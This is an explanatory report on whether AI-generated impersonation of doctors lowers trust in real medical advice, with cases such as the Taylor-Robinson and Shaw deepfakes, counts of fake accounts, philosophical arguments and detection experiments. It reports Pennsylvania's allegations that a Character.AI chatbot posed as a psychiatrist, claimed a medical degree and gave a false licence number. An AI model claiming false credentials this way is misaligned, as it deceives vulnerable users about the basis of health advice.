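# Does AI-generated impersonation of experts lower trust in real expert advice?

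## What is AI impersonation of experts, and what would lower trust mean?

AI impersonation of experts is the use of generative AI, software that produces video, speech or text on request, to present something as the words of a qualified professional. The best-documented cases are medical. Some videos alter the voice and mouth movements in a real doctor's recorded talk so that the doctor appears to recommend a supplement. Others show a fictional doctor generated by AI. These videos circulate on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, and many end with a link to a shop.

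People may believe a fake doctor and then buy a useless product or stop taking a useful drug. Less directly, people who find out about fake doctors may start to doubt real ones. Medical organisations say this is already happening. Checking this claim takes some care, because "trust in doctors" covers several things that can change independently.

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Narang notes in *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk* that the technology can replace faces, change expressions and synthesise speech. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* describes scammers who build copies of well-known physicians from television interviews, speeches and radio recordings.

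### Whose authority the fake borrows

*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), a September article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, describes AI-powered medical deception as having "many faces". For a question about trust, the most important distinction is whether the fake copies a real expert or invents one. A cloned expert is a real, named expert whose face or voice someone has copied with AI without consent. An invented expert is an AI-generated character whose makers present it as a qualified professional. People can trust a cloned expert because of the real person's record, but they have little reason to trust an invented one beyond its professional appearance, such as a white coat.

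David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool, is a children's public health doctor who works on inequality. In August 2025 a colleague emailed to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. He had no account there. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that somebody had taken footage of him from a Public Health England conference and from a parliamentary committee appearance in May 2025, and altered it so that he appeared to talk about the menopause. In the most popular clip he described "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom in which a woman who is too hot at night puts one leg outside the blanket. The clip then promoted a "natural probiotic" from Wellness Nest, a US supplements company, with a link in the profile.

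Removing the videos took six weeks. The university reported them, and TikTok replied that it had found no violation. When Taylor-Robinson and his children reported them too, TikTok agreed that they broke its rules but only limited their reach. It banned the account after Full Fact emailed the company on 24 September, and blamed a moderation error for the delay. By then the thermometer leg clip had more than 365,000 views and 459 comments, including "Exactly what I'm going through". eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* (2025), which retells the Guardian's report, counts 14 videos of him, including one in which he appeared to swear and make misogynistic remarks. Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it.

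Few of those viewers are likely to have known who Taylor-Robinson was, and anyone who looked him up would have found that the menopause isn't his field. The faker seems to have wanted a man who looked and sounded like a professor, so the clip relied far more on trust in professors and doctors generally than on trust in him. Even a friend's wife nearly believed the video until the couple's daughter pointed out that it was fake.

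The Australian endocrinologist Jonathan Shaw was a better-chosen target because he treats people with diabetes and is deputy director of the Baker Institute, a research centre for heart disease and diabetes. InSight+, a newsletter of the Medical Journal of Australia, reported his case. A Facebook advertisement led to a video in which Shaw seemed to tell the journalist Karl Stefanovic that metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, was not enough, and that doctors who still prescribed it were "idiots". The video promoted another product, which cost three to four hundred dollars, and falsely claimed that the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator, had approved it.

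Shaw was on holiday when dozens of patients began phoning the institute to ask about the treatment he appeared to recommend in the video. Looking up the expert, which might have exposed the Taylor-Robinson clip, would have made this one more convincing, because a search for Shaw's name brings up real expertise in diabetes. Repeated complaints to Facebook about the content failed, but when the institute complained about copyright instead, the video was gone in two or three hours. Shaw estimates the cost in staff time at more than $10,000.

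Some AI-generated experts are invented rather than copied from real people. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by a Spanish fact-checking organisation, describes "Dr Alejandro Gómez", a Facebook character who says in a video with more than 19,000 views that four fruits starve cancer cells. No evidence supports the claim or suggests that the doctor exists. Google's Gemini detected in the video the hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add. The post offers an e-book to viewers who comment "NATURAL", and many did. One person wrote, "Thank you for your advice, doctor."

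An invented expert can also hold a conversation. On Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for chat and role-play, a character named "Emilie" had the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Pennsylvania and its medical licensing board sued the company behind the platform, Character Technologies, on 1 May 2026, according to the law firm Dechert. Everything known about the exchange that follows comes from the state's allegations. An investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and told the bot about feeling sad and empty, according to another law firm, Cooley (2026). The broadcaster Michigan Public (2026) quotes some of the bot's replies, which brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. Asked whether it could judge if medication might help, the bot replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." Its replies also included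 a claim to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and a false Pennsylvania licence number.

The character had logged about 45,500 interactions by mid-April. Athni (2026), in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, points out that the state sued the platform under existing medical licensing law and did not sue the user who made the character. It is hard to tell what the case shows about trust. People use Character.AI for make-believe, so some unknown share of those interactions came from people who never believed Emilie was a psychiatrist.

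### How many fakes there are

The available counts are large, and none of them measures how often an ordinary person meets a fake doctor.

The Next Web's *AI-generated 'doctors' peddling fake cures on TikTok are a 'huge danger'* reports that Hallam, a British digital marketing agency, analysed 1,198 TikTok videos. Hallam found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos and in 84% of the clips that came up in searches for "health tips". The top AI-generated videos averaged 2.5 million views each. TikTok disputes the findings, saying they are "not an accurate reflection" of the platform and that a marketing agency has commercial interests. Hallam does gain from the publicity, which is a reason to check its method carefully but doesn't make the numbers wrong. The bigger problem is that it counted all AI-generated content, which would presumably include an animated kidney with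 a synthetic voice-over as well as fake doctors. If Hallam's detection was sound, at most 40% of those most-viewed videos featured AI-made doctors, and the real share could be far lower.

Maldita.es found 232 Facebook profiles and pages, in English and Spanish, that publish AI-generated health advice and together have more than 81.5 million followers. That total overstates how many people follow accounts with fake doctors. Only 36.2% of the accounts, about 84, publish videos with AI characters posing as doctors, and only 37 have a supposed doctor as their own persona. Other personas include grandmothers and traditional healers. The total also counts a person once for each account they follow.

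Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) describes a search for such accounts on TikTok. Its fact-checkers searched for "doctor advice", followed the platform's suggestions of similar accounts, and found 18 within a few hours. Most had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one account had drawn more than 14 million views. Some of the accounts used cloned experts, including two orthopaedic surgeons who host a podcast. The search shows that the fakes are easy to find for someone looking for them, but it can't show how common they are, because both the search term and the suggestions steer towards similar accounts. TikTok replied that, of the violating content it removed, it had taken down 99.3% before anyone reported it, but that figure doesn't measure how much stayed up.

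### Trust in whom, or in what

A person can trust their own doctor, the medical profession, a channel such as TikTok, or a single claim such as "metformin is a good drug for type 2 diabetes". A fake can lower trust in one of these without lowering trust in the others.

Shaw recalls a patient of many years who mentioned during a consultation having just seen him on Facebook calling metformin bad, and asked why he kept prescribing it. The patient clearly had new doubts about metformin, but still brought the question to Shaw. Trust in Shaw may even have caused those doubts, since the criticism appeared to come from him. This is a single anecdote told by the doctor himself, and a patient who had lost faith in him might not have come to the appointment.

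Shaw thinks the damage goes further. He told InSight+ that as people learn what has happened, "they become less trusting of this kind of information". That concerns trust in a channel, or at least in a type of content. He also worries about trust in the profession, because the fake made him look like a salesman with a stake in the product, which he says "tars all health care professionals". A viewer who believes the video sees an eminent doctor pushing a supplement, perhaps for money, and may think less of doctors as a result. So trust in real experts could fall among people who never detect the fakes, as well as among those who detect them and grow suspicious.

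Spillover is a change in trust in genuine sources caused by fake sources or by warnings about them. Researchers studying it must distinguish two outcomes. Discernment is how well a person separates genuine content from fake content. General scepticism is a greater readiness to doubt all content, genuine or fake.

This invented example shows the difference between better discernment and general scepticism. Suppose a viewer believes 70 of every 100 genuine doctors' videos and 50 of every 100 fake ones. The 20-point gap is a simple measure of discernment. If the viewer reads a news story about deepfake doctors and then believes 70 of the genuine videos and 30 of the fakes, discernment has doubled to 40 points. If the viewer instead believes 50 of the genuine videos and 30 of the fakes, the gap is still 20 points, and the change is general scepticism because belief in real and fake videos fell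 equally. An experimenter who showed people only fakes would record the same improvement in both cases.

### The rival hypotheses

Four hypotheses about spillover are worth testing against each other, and they make different predictions about the four objects of trust.

| Hypothesis | Own doctor | Medical profession | Channel such as TikTok | A genuine medical claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | No change | No change | No change | People believe it as before |
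| Loss of trust in the channel only | No change | No change | Falls | People doubt it on the channel and accept it in the clinic |
| Loss of trust in the profession | Falls, perhaps by less | Falls | Falls | People doubt it wherever a doctor makes it |
| Shift towards sources people can verify | Holds or rises | Holds | Falls | People doubt it when they can't check who is speaking, and accept it when they can |

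These hypotheses are hard to tell apart with ordinary measurements. A poll question such as "Do you trust doctors?" could pick up a loss of trust in the profession, but the answers might stay flat under the other three hypotheses. In an experiment where people rate a genuine doctor's video, ratings would drop whether people had lost faith in doctors or in online video. A cleaner test would present the same advice from the same doctor in two settings, one of which an impersonator could not easily enter.

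A loss of trust confined to the channel and a shift towards verifiable sources look the same on TikTok, but differ in what people do next. Someone who stops believing TikTok doctors might ask a pharmacist instead, which moves their trust somewhere safer, or ask nobody, which only loses them a source. The people who phoned the Baker Institute were asking what the new treatment was, so many of them had presumably believed the video, and their calls may not show a shift towards safer sources.

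One piece of testimony favours the narrower hypotheses. Kathy Sundstrom of IDCARE, an Australian support service for victims of scams and identity theft, told InSight+ that scammers appear to be moving from celebrities to respected people like doctors because the public has become wary of celebrity endorsements. If that's correct, people learned to distrust one kind of endorser but still trusted another, at least for a time. This is her impression from casework, and scammers could have other reasons for choosing doctors.

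Impersonation can also make genuine advice scarcer without changing trust. Colleagues have told Shaw that they refuse to make educational videos because scammers could use the footage to train a copy. If enough experts do the same, a larger share of the doctors online will be fake.

### What the medical bodies cite

The American Medical Association (AMA), the professional body for US doctors, treats it as settled that impersonation lowers trust. In a press release urging new legal protections for physicians, it states that impersonation scams "erode the patient-physician relationship" and "undermine confidence in evidence-based care". Its chief executive, John Whyte, warned in an essay for the health news site STAT that deepfake videos were "further undermining the public's already faltering trust in medical institutions" (quoted in *Federal action needed to protect patients, physicians from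 deepfakes*). Physicians in Canada make the same charge in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026).

The evidence offered for a loss of trust is mostly that the fakes exist. Narang's account of the AMA's proposals cites millions of views, stolen names and the work of Full Fact, none of which measures what patients think of their doctors. The claims also get stronger when repeated. Full Fact wrote that the videos risk damaging the reputations of the people they copy, but Narang, citing Full Fact, writes that they "are damaging" those reputations. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* makes a similar change within one story, opening with the possibility that AI content "could further erode public trust" and closing with the statement that AI is undermining it. In between are Whyte's remark that "everyone knows someone who this has impacted"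 and a study in which most clinicians failed to spot fake X-rays, neither of which is about patients' trust.

Frankie Swords, NHS England's national medical director, described clinicians seeing more patients who are "worried and confused due to false advice". Confusion isn't distrust, and these patients still went to a clinician. Think Global Health comes closest to claiming that distrust of fakes spills over to genuine sources, writing that patients "start doubting the authenticity of legitimate telehealth messages". Researchers could test this by comparing trust in genuine sources among patients who have and haven't encountered the fakes.

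The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* suggests only that impersonating a physician may damage trust in the wider health system. It cites Malkoç's *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026), which proposes a four-step mechanism in which fluent medical language makes people less wary, the copied face of a real clinician makes them less wary still, many fabricated sources create the appearance of agreement, and trust in medical institutions then declines. Malkoç acknowledges that nobody has yet validated this mechanism and offers four hypotheses to test.

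Malkoç cites one figure on trust, an odds ratio of 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.48) for distrusting the health care system among people who often come across health misinformation on social media. Malkoç describes this as "1.66 times more likely", which overstates it, because odds are not probabilities. If 30 in 100 people who rarely see misinformation distrust the system, an odds ratio of 1.66 implies about 42 in 100 among those who often see it, with a range of roughly 32 to 52 across the confidence interval. That is still a sizeable gap, but it doesn't show whether exposure causes distrust or distrust leads to exposure. People who already distrust hospitals probably follow more accounts that sell miracle cures, so such a survey would count them as both exposed and distrustful even if no fake had changed their minds. The figure also covers health misinformation in general, which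 people were spreading long before AI could impersonate doctors.

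## How far should a careful person's trust fall when impostors are common?

Some loss of trust in online doctors is reasonable, because a viewer who learns that fake doctors are common on TikTok should trust the doctors there less. So before asking whether impersonation has damaged trust, it helps to know how much trust a careful person would lose.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that genuine doctors' advice is right 90% of the time and impostors' advice is right 20% of the time. (Impostors are sometimes right because a fake doctor who also tells people to sleep more is more convincing.) If 10 of every 100 doctor videos on a platform are fake, the 90 genuine ones supply 81 pieces of right advice and the fakes supply 2, so a video that nobody has checked is right 83% of the time. If 40 of every 100 are fake, the sum is 54 plus 8, or 62%. With f for the share of fakes,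 the general formula is

P(right) = 0.9(1 − f) + 0.2f = 0.9 − 0.7f

and every ten-point rise in the share of fakes costs seven points of reliability. At a clinic with no impostors, f is zero and the advice is right 90% of the time, whatever happens on TikTok.

Suppose the viewer can check whether the doctor really made the video. The check removes three quarters of the fakes but also wrongly rejects a tenth of the genuine videos. Of 100 videos on the platform with 40% fakes, 54 genuine videos and 10 fakes pass. About 50.6 of those 64 are right, which is 79%. The impostors had lowered accuracy by 28 points, and the check restores 17 of them, but the viewer loses six genuine videos and spends some effort checking.

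### When doubt may fairly spread to the profession

In this example, the doctors' advice was right 90% of the time throughout, and only the share of fakes changed. The fakes are therefore evidence about the channel, so a careful viewer would trust advice on TikTok less and advice from the clinic as much as before.

Learning about fakes can be a reason to trust doctors more. Someone who has never heard of deepfakes might watch 100 videos on the platform with 40% fakes, later find that 62 were right, and conclude that doctors are right only 62% of the time. If somebody then points out which 40 videos were fake, the viewer can see that the real doctors were right in 54 of 60 videos. Before that, the viewer had unfairly blamed doctors for the impostors' mistakes. Anyone who thought less of doctors after seeing Jonathan Shaw apparently sell a supplement should likewise think better of them on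 learning that the video was fake.

The philosopher Keith Harris argues in *Real Fakes* (2022) that a fake is a reason to doubt only the genuine items to which it is relevant. Lies are common on a used-car lot, which is a good reason to doubt what a salesman says about a car, but no reason to doubt people on unconnected subjects. Harris admits that it is hard to state a rule for relevance. An AI clone of a diabetes specialist is clearly relevant to other online videos about diabetes, and probably to online videos by dermatologists. It's much harder to see how it is relevant to a dermatologist whom the patient meets in a hospital.

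Doubt should go further when impostors get into the setting itself. The 90% figure for the clinic assumes there are no impostors, and a phone call or video consultation from an unfamiliar number doesn't come with that assurance. Doubt should also go further when the fakes reveal problems with real doctors. The 90% itself would be in question if supplement sellers were paying licensed doctors for the use of their faces, or if medical regulators knew of doctors selling useless cures and did nothing.

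A careful person should also doubt some messages within a channel more than others. Harris argues that the threat depends on how likely people are to make and spread convincing fakes of a given kind, which depends partly on their motives. Fraudsters have an obvious reason to fake a doctor who sells something and much less reason to fake one who recommends hand-washing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the doctor videos on the platform sell a product and 70% of those are fake, while only 10% of the others are. The overall share of fakes is still 40%, but the videos that sell something are right 41% of the time and the rest 83%. A viewer who assumes every video is 62% likely to be right trusts the ones that sell something too much and the others too little.

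### Doubting more without discerning better

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty. It can separate a viewer's discernment from general scepticism. Each video seems fake to some degree, perhaps because of a stiff mouth or an odd claim. Fakes seem more fake on average, but some genuine videos look more suspicious than some fakes. The viewer calls a video fake when it seems fake enough to pass a personal threshold.

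Let H be the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and F the share of genuine videos that the viewer wrongly calls fake. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the average impression from a fake and the average impression from a genuine video, in standard deviations, so it measures discernment. The criterion is the position of the threshold. A high c means that the viewer rarely calls anything fake, and a fall in c means growing general scepticism. (The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which is a convenient approximation.)

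Suppose a viewer calls 40% of fakes and 10% of genuine videos fake. Sensitivity, the difference between the z-scores of these two rates, is −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03. The criterion c, which is higher when the viewer is more reluctant to call a video fake, is 0.77. After reading about deepfake doctors, the viewer calls 60% of fakes and 22% of genuine videos fake. Sensitivity is still 1.03, but c has fallen to 0.26. The viewer catches more fakes only because they have become more suspicious of all videos. Some experiments on deepfake warnings have found this pattern.

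Subtraction alone would have missed this, because the gap between belief in genuine videos and belief in fakes grew from 30 points before the news story (90% against 60%) to 38 points after it (78% against 40%), which looks like better discernment. The gap widened because viewers' threshold for rejecting a video started so high that most videos of either kind fell short of it. As the threshold moves towards the middle, rejections of fakes rise faster than rejections of genuine videos, without any gain in skill. In the earlier example of general scepticism, where belief fell from 70% to 50% for genuine videos and from 50% to 30% for fakes, the two methods agree that discernment stayed the same, because those figures lie evenly around one half. Researchers who report only the gap can mistake greater suspicion for better discernment, or the reverse.

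General scepticism can still be the right response when fakes are common. If 40 of every 100 videos are fake, the viewer in this example makes 30 mistakes before reading the news story (believing 24 fakes and doubting 6 genuine videos) and about 29 after it. If only 10 in 100 are fake, the same change raises the number of mistakes from 15 to about 24, while a viewer who believed every video would make only 10. A fall in c alone therefore doesn't show whether people have become too suspicious. That also depends on how common fakes are, which the available counts don't establish, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Believing a fake that tells people to stop taking metformin may do more harm than ignoring several genuine videos.

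The check in the first example caught 75% of fakes and wrongly rejected 10% of genuine videos, which gives a d′ of 1.96, nearly twice the viewer's. To match it, the viewer would need new information, such as confirmation from the doctor's hospital, because a change in attitude can't raise d′.

### Whether video still counts as evidence

Some philosophers think the harm goes beyond lower trust in one channel. Don Fallis gives one version of this argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). A video of an event carries information to the extent that the video is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Deepfakes make it more likely that a video exists of something that never happened, so genuine videos carry less information too. Harris explains Fallis's comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have very similar colouring.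 Where both live, a predator can learn less from the colouring about whether a snake is venomous.

Shaw's case, again with invented numbers, shows how much deepfakes can weaken video as evidence. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 1% chance that a leading diabetes specialist would denounce metformin on camera. Suppose also that a video would turn up half the time if this had happened, and that a false one would turn up one time in 200 if it hadn't. The video is then 100 times likelier if the event is real, so seeing it should raise the patient's estimate from 1% to about 50%. If cheap deepfakes raise the chance of a false video to one in ten, the video is only five times likelier if the event is real, and the estimate should rise only to about 5%.

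A patient who reasoned like this would have kept taking metformin, so getting less information from a video doesn't always harm the viewer. The harm comes when a surprising claim is true. If a real specialist warned on camera that a common drug had a newly discovered danger, the careful patient would discount that warning just as much. Advice that people already expect from doctors, such as to stop smoking, loses very little credibility because it hardly needs the video as evidence.

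The size of the problem depends mostly on how common fakes are. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) draw on the study of animal signals to answer Fallis. They accept that deepfakes make false positives more likely but argue that the resulting threat may still be negligible. Their argument fits the platform with few fakes, where reliability falls from 90% to 83%, much better than the one where it falls to 62%.

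Matthews is more pessimistic in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*. On one theory of knowledge, a person knows something only if the belief is "safe", meaning the person could not easily have held it and been wrong. Matthews argues that even one sophisticated deepfake can make a viewer's true beliefs from online video unsafe, if the viewer could easily have watched it. This may be right about the word "knowledge", but it matters less to someone deciding what to believe. If one video in a thousand is fake, the formula above gives a reliability of 89.93%, so a patient who has lost "knowledge" in this sense has almost as much reason to follow the advice as before.

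In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Regina Rini (2020) argues that recordings act as a backstop for testimony, the word of others. People can depend on testimony because speakers expect to lose their reputation if they lie or talk nonsense, and recordings strengthen that expectation. Sometimes a recording corrects the record, as when President Nixon's own tape showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry. More often nobody plays any tape, and people speak carefully because someone might be recording.

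Rini thinks the main danger of deepfakes is that, after enough public disputes over whether a clip is real, people will distrust recordings in general, not that they will believe the fakes. People would then trust a recording about as much as a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it. Guilty people could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, a benefit that legal scholars call the liar's dividend. With less fear of exposure, people would have less reason to tell the truth.

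People have known for decades that photographs can be faked, and testimony has survived. Rini argues that fake video is different because people can still check a doubtful photograph against video, but have nothing comparable to check a video against. She adds that faking a video used to take so much time and money that nobody could do it overnight to win an argument. She describes her predictions as speculative.

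Rini's argument applies less directly to medical advice than it may seem to. A video of a doctor is evidence that the doctor said something, and the doctor's word is evidence that it's true. Deepfakes break the first link. The second never depended much on recordings, because people test medical claims with trials and second opinions. Rini also allows that the backstop may cover only public events, since most people don't expect anyone to record their private conversations. A consultation is private, so trust in a family doctor probably never rested on the chance that a recording would turn up.

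Rini's worry could extend to the medical profession through the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real recordings as fake. Suppose a licensed doctor sells a useless cure on camera and, when a patient complains, claims the video is a deepfake. If that excuse often worked, dishonest doctors would have less to fear, and advice from real doctors could become less reliable. A careful person would then have a reason to trust the profession less. But medical regulators can also check bank records and prescriptions and interview witnesses, so disputing the video might not be enough to clear the doctor.

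Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks that alarm of this kind starts from a mistaken picture of how people learn from recordings. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) compares recordings to instruments such as thermometers. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, and on the standards they follow, just as someone who watches a video relies on a practice of filming, editing and publishing. People have always broken the rules of that practice to some degree, so deepfakes make video less reliable without turning it into a different kind of evidence.

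The history of faked pictures is his best evidence. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold multiple-exposure photographs as pictures of spirits, the New York World asked who could ever trust a photograph again. Two years later the photographer Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by putting the heads of Paris Communards on actors' bodies, and sold them as real. Filmmakers used toy boats to show naval battles of the Spanish-American War. Newspapers routinely faked pictures until journalists came to see themselves as professionals committed to facts, and "fake" changed from a neutral trade term to an insult. Trust in press photographs grew because photographers joined a community that punished fakers.

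Habgood-Coote seems right that the loss is a matter of degree. The formula for reliability is a straight line, so there is no point at which video suddenly stops being evidence. But a fall from 90% to 62% is still large, and Habgood-Coote also says that the aim is not to make readers complacent.

Other parts of the case are weaker. He pointed out in 2023 that most deepfakes were crude and that good ones took skill and computing power, but by 2025 an anonymous account could fake Taylor-Robinson well enough to nearly fool a friend's wife. Crude fakes may work too, since Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that the believability of visual misinformation doesn't necessarily depend on its technical quality. The remedy from newspaper history worked on photographers who had names, employers and reputations to lose. An anonymous supplement seller has none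 of these, so the pressure would have to fall on platforms and payment companies. The history also includes no measure of how far trust in photographs fell in the decades before the new standards took hold.

### Whether fakes drive out genuine doctors

The share of fakes has been fixed so far, but it may grow on its own if genuine doctors respond to the fakes by leaving. The economist George Akerlof described such a process for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), "lemon" being American slang for a bad car. Sellers know whether their cars are good but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, and some decide not to sell. This lowers the average and the price again, and the cycle repeats until mostly lemons are left.

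In a version for doctors, with invented numbers, a genuine video is worth 100 points to a viewer and a fake is worth nothing. Viewers can't tell them apart, so every video earns the average value in attention or new patients. Making a video takes between 40 and 80 points' worth of a doctor's time and effort, with doctors spread evenly across that range. If 10 of 100 videos are fake, the reward is 90 and every doctor continues. If 40 are fake, the reward is 60, and the half of the doctors who put in more than that stop. That leaves 30 genuine videos and 40 fakes, so the reward drops to 43. Only about four doctors continue, which lowers the reward to 10, and then they stop too. Reliability fell along a straight line when the number of doctors was fixed, but here a moderate rise in fakes makes every real doctor stop posting.

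The comparison with used cars fails in several places. Akerlof's buyers know lemons are common and protect themselves by paying less, but the people who thanked the invented "Dr Alejandro Gómez" for his advice hadn't lowered their trust. As long as viewers underestimate the share of fakes, they go on rewarding genuine doctors, so those doctors aren't driven out as Akerlof's good sellers are, although viewers are still harmed. Many doctors also make videos for reasons other than attention or income, such as public health, and some might post more when they see fakes spreading. Finally, Shaw's colleagues were put off by a fear of being copied, which sellers of good cars don't face.

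False identity is also easier to check than hidden quality. A patient can ask a hospital whether a doctor works there and whether a video is really the doctor's, while a buyer can't look up a fault that only the seller knows about. Akerlof discussed institutions that keep markets working when quality is hidden, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors. Licensing lets patients trust a doctor whose skill they can't judge. Impostors exploit that trust when they put on a white coat or, like the chatbot "Emilie", give a false licence number, so licensing protects patients from them only if the patients check that the licence belongs to the person speaking.

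## How do people judge real and AI-generated medical sources?

Few people who see a doctor on TikTok will look up a licence, so most people judge the doctor mainly by what they see and hear. To test whether fake doctors damage trust in real ones, researchers could show a fake clinician to a random half of the participants and something else to the other half, then ask everyone how much they trust real clinicians.

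No published study seems to have tested whether AI-generated impersonation of clinicians lowers trust in real ones. According to Malkoç's *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, few studies test how synthetic clinicians influence an audience, and controlled comparisons of a real clinician with an unauthorised clone making the same false claim are "quite limited". Malkoç hypothesises, but has not tested, that repeated exposure to deepfakes erodes trust in real clinicians, most sharply among people who already distrust institutions. Malkoç suggests testing this with surveys that follow people over time, which could capture months of exposure, unlike a single session.

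The closest study to a direct test of whether AI impersonation lowers trust in real doctors is *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, an experiment with 1,250 people in the UK. It tested whether attacking a witness's credibility makes a deepfake warning work better. Some participants watched a deepfake of a witness whom a voiceover introduced as Dr Anjali Patel, a "respected local GP". Others saw a version that undermined her credibility, and a control group saw no deepfake. Adding a question about real GPs at the end would bring this design close to the missing test.

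The other available studies measure parts of the process: whether people notice fakes, how much credibility a medical title adds, what happens when another source contradicts a doctor, and how patients react when they know AI is involved.

### Whether viewers notice a fake

In *Fooled Twice* (2021), Nils Köbis, Barbora Doležalová and Ivan Soraperra asked 210 people to judge whether videos were authentic. The participants couldn't do this reliably, and they mistook deepfakes for authentic videos more often than the reverse. Neither raising their awareness of the problem nor paying them for correct answers helped. They also overestimated their ability.

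Fakes have improved a lot since then. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent video models to make 2,420 clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The clips are not about medicine, but their format resembles that of a fake doctor's video. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips from this set and two other deepfake collections. The volunteers were not told that half the clips were fake.

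| Clips | Fakes that viewers called fake | Genuine clips that viewers called fake | Discernment (d′, calculated from the two rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ (face swaps and animated faces) | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 (altered and animated speakers) | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 |
| DF26 (whole scenes from recent models) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |

Viewers wrongly rejected about a quarter of the genuine clips in each collection, so they were about equally suspicious throughout, but they found fewer clues in the newer fakes.

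Detection also varied widely between tools. Viewers caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, made from the first frame of a real video. They called 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so they could barely tell these LTX clips from real footage (d′ is close to zero). Someone who wants to clone a known doctor could start from a real frame too. The clips of David Taylor-Robinson instead put new mouth movements on real footage. Among the DeepSpeak fakes, viewers caught 45.3% of those made this way with LatentSync and 82.6% of those made with a similar tool, Diff2Lip.

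These rates could be too low or too high for fake doctors on social media. The volunteers had no sound and only five seconds, so they couldn't notice an odd voice or an absurd claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone. But the volunteers were also looking for fakes, and most people scrolling through TikTok aren't. A phone call gives people fewer clues than a video. In a study that the report cites, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

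People may also have become too ready to call things AI, which would hurt real doctors who post videos. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) report such a bias in *Synthetic Realities*, but their figures don't support a general one. They showed 87 people 36 silent clips of historical scenes, film scenes and natural environments, and participants judged 60% correctly. Averaged over the three generation methods, participants called 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the genuine clips AI, so they answered "AI" about 47% of the time, though half the clips were AI-generated. They were too suspicious only of genuine natural scenery, about half of which they took for AI.

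Some evidence about cloned experts comes from clinics that cloned their own doctors with the doctors' consent. In *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education*, Chen, Stinnett and colleagues (2026) showed a six-minute video with AI copies of two ophthalmologists to 30 adults who were due for surgery on misaligned eyes. On average, the patients rated their agreement that they had been unaware the video was AI-generated at 4.3, where 5 meant strong agreement. Three commented that one of the copies looked unnatural. The patients had little reason to look for a fake because their own clinic had given them the video, and the study did not compare it with a genuine recording. Knowing a doctor well may not help people much in spotting a fake. The Next Web reports that, according to the American Medical Association's chief executive, a doctor's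 own mother believed a fabricated video of her daughter.

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, recorded an actor giving a seven-minute lesson on viruses and made versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. In a 2023 experiment with 365 US adults, flaws in the deepfakes lowered ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the message was, though viewers learned about as much from them as from the original recording.

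In an earlier experiment, the same researchers laid a faint ghost image over the genuine recording without using AI, and its credibility also fell. A real doctor with a bad webcam may therefore lose some credibility for much the same reason as a poorly made fake. As fakes get cleaner, picture quality will become a less reliable guide to which doctors are real.

### How much trust a medical title lends

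An unnoticed fake benefits from the trust that real doctors have earned. Experiments that change only the stated source of advice can show how much more people trust it when it is attributed to a doctor.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, ran an experiment with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. They randomly assigned each participant to read advice from a licensed nurse answering through an online portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Each participant read three conversations, about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs to have children later.

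Across the first two conversations, the human nurse's advice averaged 3.53 on a five-point credibility scale, against 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI sources was not statistically significant. Participants also agreed more strongly that the patient should follow the human nurse's advice (3.36 on a four-point scale, against 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT). Naming a human professional as the source therefore raised credibility by three or four tenths of a point, a modest advantage.

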